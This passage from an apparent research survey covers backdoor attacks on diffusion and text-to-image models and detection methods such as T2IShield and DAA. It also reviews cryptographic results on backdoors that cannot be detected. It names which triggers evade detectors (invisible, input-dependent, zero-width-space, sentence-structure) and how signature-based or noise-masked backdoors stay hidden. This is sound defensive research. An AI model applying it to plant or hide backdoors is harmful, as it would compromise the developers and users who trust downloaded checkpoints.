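Mo and colleagues also tried weakening the triggers. At a tenth of the original strength, TrojDiff's trigger sometimes escaped detection, but the backdoor also badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures. They conclude that a defender would notice such a model anyway. Their argument holds for a hand-drawn trigger that the attacker fades, but it is less convincing for the invisible trigger of Li, Ma and Cheng, which is faint by design and didn't harm ordinary pictures in their own tests.

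Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, included this invisible trigger in a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences. They measured how far Elijah's repair moved the triggered output away from the target picture:

| Attack | Error before repair | Increase after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Invisible trigger | 0.095 | 0.00 |

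The repair had no effect on the invisible trigger and little on TrojDiff, for which Elijah's coefficient is wrong. However, the invisible backdoor was already weak before the repair in this benchmark, and its FID of 58 was far worse than the 12 its inventors reported, so Lin and colleagues may not have reproduced it well. They also used TERD to check starting noise for triggers. It made no mistakes on BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, but they give no result for the invisible trigger.

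A trigger that depends on the input is even harder to find. Elijah and TERD both search for a single shift that works on every input, but the trigger in Li, Ma and Cheng's attack on photo repair is different for each photograph. Elijah did detect a backdoored photo-repair model whose trigger was fixed.

Timing can also hide a backdoor. Aiken and colleagues designed theirs so that the model behaves like a clean one until a later stage of generation, and its payload is a small square on otherwise varied pictures. Elijah searches only the first step and relies on the pictures being uniform, so it would probably miss this backdoor for both reasons.

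### Triggers in the prompt

In a text-to-image model the trigger is usually in the prompt, so searching the starting noise won't find it. Mo and colleagues excluded such attacks, arguing that a defender can stop them by cleaning the text encoder or inspecting the prompts. These defenses work against Struppek's backdoor but not against BadT2I, which leaves the text encoder clean and can use an invisible trigger.

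Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, look for traces of the trigger in cross-attention, the part of the U-Net that connects the prompt to the picture. At each step, cross-attention determines how strongly each token influences each part of the picture, and the values for one token form a map. For a prompt about a man near a beach, the map for "beach" is normally strongest where the beach appears. The researchers found that a trigger makes the other tokens' maps resemble its own, presumably because it has to override the rest of the prompt to produce the payload.

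Their simpler detector averages each token's map over 50 steps and measures how much the maps differ:

F = average over tokens of ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here Mᵢ is the map for token i and M̄ is the average of all the maps. The detector flags the prompt if F is below 2.5. A second detector uses a trained classifier to compare the maps in more detail. On Struppek's attack and VillanDiffusion, the second detector had an average F1 score of 88.9%, compared with 86.5% for the first. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

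Even so, in the VillanDiffusion test, where half of the prompts contained a trigger, about a third of the simpler detector's alarms were false. Triggers would be far rarer in ordinary use, so nearly all of its alarms would be false.

T2IShield then finds the trigger by cutting a flagged prompt in half, generating a picture from each half and keeping the half whose picture resembles the full prompt's picture. It repeats this until one token remains, or treats the flag as a false alarm if neither half matches. To remove the backdoor, it edits the text encoder so that the model treats this token like an empty prompt. Across 16 triggers, this lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 1%.

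Lin and colleagues tested the repair on five attacks that replace a dog with a cat. It removed the payload every time, but the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts fell from between 71% and 84% to zero. Wang and colleagues had found instead that repaired models produced images much like those from clean prompts, so the benchmark's version of the repair may have been faulty. Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms, another defence in the benchmark, preserved ordinary accuracy but did not reliably weaken the attacks. It lowered EvilEdit's success rate from 61% to 45% but raised BadT2I's from 40% to 83%.

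### Newer detectors and newer triggers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the same team that developed T2IShield, reported that its detectors did poorly on later attacks. Their paper, *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced a replacement called DAA. It follows the token that marks the end of the prompt and normally summarises its meaning. During the first steps of generation, this token's attention map changes faster than those of the other tokens if the prompt is clean, but more slowly if it contains a trigger. DAA adds up the difference over a few steps and flags the prompt if the total is too low.

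The table compares T2IShield's simpler detector with the better version of DAA. A ROC-AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Trigger | T2IShield, F1 | DAA, F1 | T2IShield, ROC-AUC | DAA, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek's attack | A look-alike letter | 96.9% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | A word | 80.0% | 96.5% | 88.9% | 99.5% |
| EvilEdit | A phrase | 7.8% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 80.2% |
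| IBA | A sentence structure | 0.7% | 66.7% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| BadT2I | A zero-width space | 22.2% | 60.5% | 59.9% | 61.3% |

The F1 scores make the difference look larger than it is. Half of the test prompts contained triggers, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 66.7%. DAA does no better than that on the last two attacks. For IBA, which responds to the order of the phrases in a sentence, both detectors rank the prompts well, but their thresholds are badly placed. DAA's threshold was set using other triggers planted by the same five attacks, while T2IShield kept its original one. Neither detector ranks the BadT2I prompts much better than chance, which is a more basic problem than a badly placed threshold.

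DAA is also faster than T2IShield, which takes about 3 seconds. DAA needs only the first six steps, so it can stop a prompt after 0.4 seconds, before the model has finished the picture.

An attacker may avoid any trace that appears in normal operation, so SET, the detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), deliberately disturbs the model. It multiplies the attention scores by a constant before the model converts them into shares of attention. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, they receive 73% and 27% of the attention. Doubling the scores changes this to 88% and 12%. SET then measures how much the output of the attention layers changes at each step. Clean prompts usually produce small, smooth changes, and triggered prompts produce larger and less regular ones.

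SET learns the normal range from a small set of clean prompts and needs no examples of triggers. Li and colleagues report that it raised ROC-AUC by an average of 9.1% over the best earlier method, with particularly large gains for triggers such as IBA's. An attacker who hasn't prepared for SET can therefore no longer rely on a sentence-structure trigger to escape detection.

### Checking one downloaded checkpoint

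Elijah and TERD test a checkpoint before anyone uses it, whereas T2IShield, DAA and SET test one prompt at a time. These three can find a backdoor in a text-to-image checkpoint in advance only if the developer happens to try the trigger. Li and colleagues note that searching such a checkpoint for triggers is difficult because there are so many possible prompts.

A developer could still use DAA for a limited search. Stable Diffusion's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. Adding each one to an ordinary prompt and running DAA at 0.4 seconds per prompt would take less than six hours on one graphics card. Even a 1% false alarm rate would leave about 490 tokens to check by eye. The search would also miss triggers that are sentence structures, and most that are phrases.

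These methods have mostly been tested on small or old models. Elijah and TERD were tested on images up to 256 pixels wide. The T2IShield and DAA tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a few on closely related models, and the defence tests in BackdoorDM used version 1.5. These tests provide little evidence about current large image generators and none about video, which Lin and colleagues list as future work. Some newer image models process the prompt and the image in a single attention step, so a defender would have to adapt the detectors to use them on those models.

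For a model that starts from noise alone or repairs photographs, TERD is the best of these methods to run first, and its code is public. The developer needs clean models to set the threshold, but they can be small. Mo and colleagues reused their CIFAR-10 threshold on larger face models without an error. A developer who has no clean models can generate 16 pictures from the recovered shift, as Elijah does, and check whether they are all the same, which would be a good reason to reject the checkpoint.

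For a text-to-image model, the developer can restore the original text encoder, delete invisible characters from prompts and run DAA on incoming requests, with a threshold set on their own clean prompts. When DAA flags a prompt, the developer can regenerate the image from the same starting noise with one word removed at a time. If the user asked for a dog but got a cat, and removing an apparently irrelevant word brings back the dog, that word is probably the trigger.

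## What theory says about backdoors that cannot be found

Attackers who know how a detector works can often train a backdoor that evades it, and defenders can then improve the detector. But cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The proofs depend on how the attacker plants the backdoor and on what the defender can compare the model with.

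### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied outsourced training in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets it change any rejection to an approval by altering a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

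The definition compares an honest training procedure with one that also plants a backdoor. A test receives a classifier from one of the two and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

P(alarm for a backdoored classifier) − P(alarm for an honest one)

A test's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the network grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. In the black-box version, the test can only send inputs to the network and use the outputs. In the white-box version, it can also use all the weights and the training data.

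### Signatures and hidden patterns

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which publishers also use to sign model files. The attacker adds a part to the classifier that reads each input as a message with a signature. If the signature is valid, this part changes the classifier's output. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can make an input that triggers the backdoor. This works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

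A defender who reads the weights may recognise the signature check and reject the model. But the defender still can't construct an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, and collecting triggered inputs doesn't help to make new ones. A trigger search would therefore fail even if the defender knew about the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that further training by gradient descent never changes it. A developer who tried to fine-tune such a network would see no progress and would probably become suspicious. However, most natural versions of the signature check resist gradient descent without this rewrite.

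The white-box result is stronger but covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features. Training adjusts only the output layer and leaves the hidden layer's weights at their random starting values. The attacker draws these values from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a pattern along a secret direction. Shifting an input along this direction moves the hidden units together and changes the decision.

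The proof works by reduction. If an efficient test could recognise these backdoored networks, anyone could build a network from a list of numbers and use the test to find out whether the numbers contained a hidden pattern. For networks with cosine units, this would solve lattice problems that underlie post-quantum cryptography. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, it would solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a slight excess of variance along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries. Researchers believe both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

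Because the attacker manipulates only the random numbers, a verifier who repeated the training with those numbers would find nothing wrong. The client could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers, but not if the trainer also designs the training.

This backdoor has its own weaknesses. The same key works for every input, so someone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the cosine version, someone without the key can change decisions at least as effectively by other means.

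### Deeper networks and real checkpoints

Bogdanov's team extended the white-box result to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer is random and untrained, and it compresses the input; the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much; and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The attacker knows a secret change that turns any input into a different one with almost the same output. This could help someone get a forbidden picture past a filter. Such pairs of inputs also exist for networks of this kind without the backdoor, but nobody can find them efficiently.

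Even a defender with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell a backdoored network from a clean one. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, the defender's advantage over guessing is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For hundredfold compression, that limit is 0.1. An honest trainer could use the same secret to prove who trained a model. The theorem doesn't cover most popular checkpoints, because their first layer is trained.

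In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to that of a developer who downloads a checkpoint. They backdoored pretrained image classifiers and added random noise to hide the change. They proved that, under the sparse PCA assumption, no efficient test can reliably distinguish the result from the original model with only the noise added. Knowing the original weights does not help the defender tell the two apart.

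Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that a model with added noise isn't a naturally occurring clean model. Choudhary's team argue that the noisy model is still clean, so a sound detector shouldn't flag it. This is a fair requirement for a detector that has to prove a model is backdoored. But a developer who has the original model can reject a supposed fine-tune just because it contains unexplained noise.

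The experiments on CIFAR-10 reveal another difference:

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, original plus noise | Accuracy, backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

For the first two networks, an ordinary accuracy test would often distinguish the backdoored model from the noisy one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow ever wider and gives no rate at which the advantage shrinks. But it shows that the guarantee can fail at practical sizes. The Vision Transformer is more worrying, because its accuracy hardly changed. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the networks and datasets tested.

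Eggen and colleagues backdoored similar networks without adding noise. They conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but have no proof, and they assume the defender has no clean model. A developer who had the clean model could see that only the output layer had changed.

Two other constructions concern language models. Eggen and colleagues describe how Kalavasis's team used program obfuscation to hide a backdoor from anyone who reads the weights. Obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that the proof requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated programs. Draguns's team built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. No efficient search can find an input that activates their backdoor, but it isn't fully hidden from someone who inspects the weights.

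### When a defender can win

A defender may not need to judge the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who receives one input at a time and has to decide whether it is the trigger, as a runtime monitor does. They formulated this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a class F.
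2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from F. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

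max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

Here VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the complexity of the class as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Θ means "up to a constant factor". If we ignore that factor, the defender has a 99.9% chance of winning when the class has dimension 1,000 and the backdoor fires on one input in a million. For the same class, if the backdoor fires on one input in a thousand, the defender can only guess.

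A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to defend against in this game, although it is harder to find with random test prompts. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function and trains a new function on them. A sample of 1/(5ε) inputs has at most about a 20% chance of containing one on which *f* and *f*\* differ, so the new function usually learns nothing about the backdoor. The defender repeats this with many samples and raises an alarm if most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect function on the given input. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which trains a clean model to imitate the suspect, uses a similar idea.

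The formula is little reassurance for large neural networks, because their VC dimension is enormous. The optimal strategy also takes exponential time. A defender with limited computing power can still win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all logic circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and secure program obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can represent such circuits.

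For some classes, the defender can do better by examining how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf 30 tests deep with probability 2⁻³⁰. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches any leaf that deep is at most about one in a million. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs needs such a deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever an input reaches one. Nobody has found an equally simple rule for neural networks.

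The random choice of trigger is a serious limitation, since someone who re-releases a checkpoint can choose the trigger. Christiano's team required a random trigger because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the backdoor undetectable. The positive results therefore don't apply to most attacks on checkpoints, but the negative result still does, because an attacker who can choose any trigger can also pick one at random.

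### Backdoors that a model has to learn

In the undetectability proofs, the attacker sets the weights directly or controls the random numbers used to produce them, but most attackers in the experiments described earlier fine-tuned a model on examples. Khilar, whose test recovered trigger words from weight differences, argues that this is why such detection is possible despite the theorems, citing Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

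Kaneko's argument concerns V, the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. Suppose the attacker's training receives information about V only through labels showing which training inputs should produce the payload. If the finished model responds correctly to new inputs, the training has learned V from examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn V by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn V from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

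Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which lists were triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's model with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's model had memorised much of its training data but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new lists.

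The argument gives no guarantee against attackers who combine fine-tuning with direct weight edits. Kaneko excludes such edits, along with manipulated random numbers and training inputs optimised against a secret key. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a checkpoint on clean data to improve it and then writes the trigger rule into the weights. The rule need not be learnable, because the labels contain no information about the trigger. Kurita's embedding surgery already combined poisoned training with direct edits, though its trigger was a simple rare word. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that uses any of these excluded methods to achieve cryptographic hardness.

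Even for pure fine-tuning, the theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a developer who has just downloaded a checkpoint does not have. Kaneko acknowledges this and limits the claim to reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. In one test, the defender obtained examples by running an existing trigger search method that was given the payload. This worked fairly well when the trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to appear, but mostly failed with ten.

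Khilar's result doesn't follow from Kaneko's theorem, because the test used no triggered examples. The attackers who evaded the test had also planted their backdoors with examples. A learnable trigger rule can leave a trace in the weights, but the proof doesn't show that a particular test will detect it.

### Cleaning answers without looking for a backdoor

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that removes backdoors without deciding whether a model has one. They compare it to washing hands without first checking them for germs. The defence builds on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

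Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for

(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

This takes three calls to the program, and all three are correct with probability 0.85³, or 61%. The user repeats the calculation with new values of *u* and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct. This works even if P gives the wrong answer for *x* + *y*, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

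The same idea works for a model if the correct answers have enough mathematical structure. For instance, if the correct output is a linear function of the input, the defender can calculate it for one input from the model's answers to other inputs. The defender picks those other inputs so that each looks like a random ordinary input, on which an accurate model is usually right. The attacker may control the model's answer to an input of the attacker's choice, but can't corrupt most ordinary answers without making the model visibly inaccurate.

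Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two groups of tasks. When the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can clean one answer at a time. When they are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few of the inputs, the defender can produce an entire clean model. In both cases, the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The proofs rely only on assumptions about the model that the defender can check, and the defender doesn't need the model's weights.

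The assumptions about the task are much more demanding. Nobody has shown that writing code or drawing pictures has this kind of structure, so the method doesn't yet protect the checkpoints that developers usually download. The 2022 paper analysed a method with weaker assumptions, which averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. But it works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and it fails if the attacker can corrupt the answers to all the nearby inputs.

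### Theorems and practical detectors

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* concludes from the theorems that no detector can be complete, and that researchers can compare detectors only on a given class of backdoors. This holds for detectors meant to work on every possible network. But none of the results above shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from a developer who has the exact clean base model and expects an ordinary fine-tune. The random-feature backdoors replace starting weights that the developer could check against the base model, Choudhary's leaves unexplained noise, and Eggen's assumes that no clean model is available. If the publisher of the base model is the attacker, the developer has no clean model to compare against.

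The theorems also don't explain why the practical detectors miss backdoors. For example, BAIT missed some backdoors because it assumes fixed wording, and a better test might catch them.

Khilar points out that anyone who recovers a trigger can confirm it by running the model, so a method for recovering triggers also detects backdoors. A method for detecting backdoors doesn't necessarily recover triggers, because in the signature construction a defender may see the signature check in the weights and still be unable to produce a triggering input. A developer who finds an unexplained mechanism of this kind should therefore reject the checkpoint, even if every trigger search fails.
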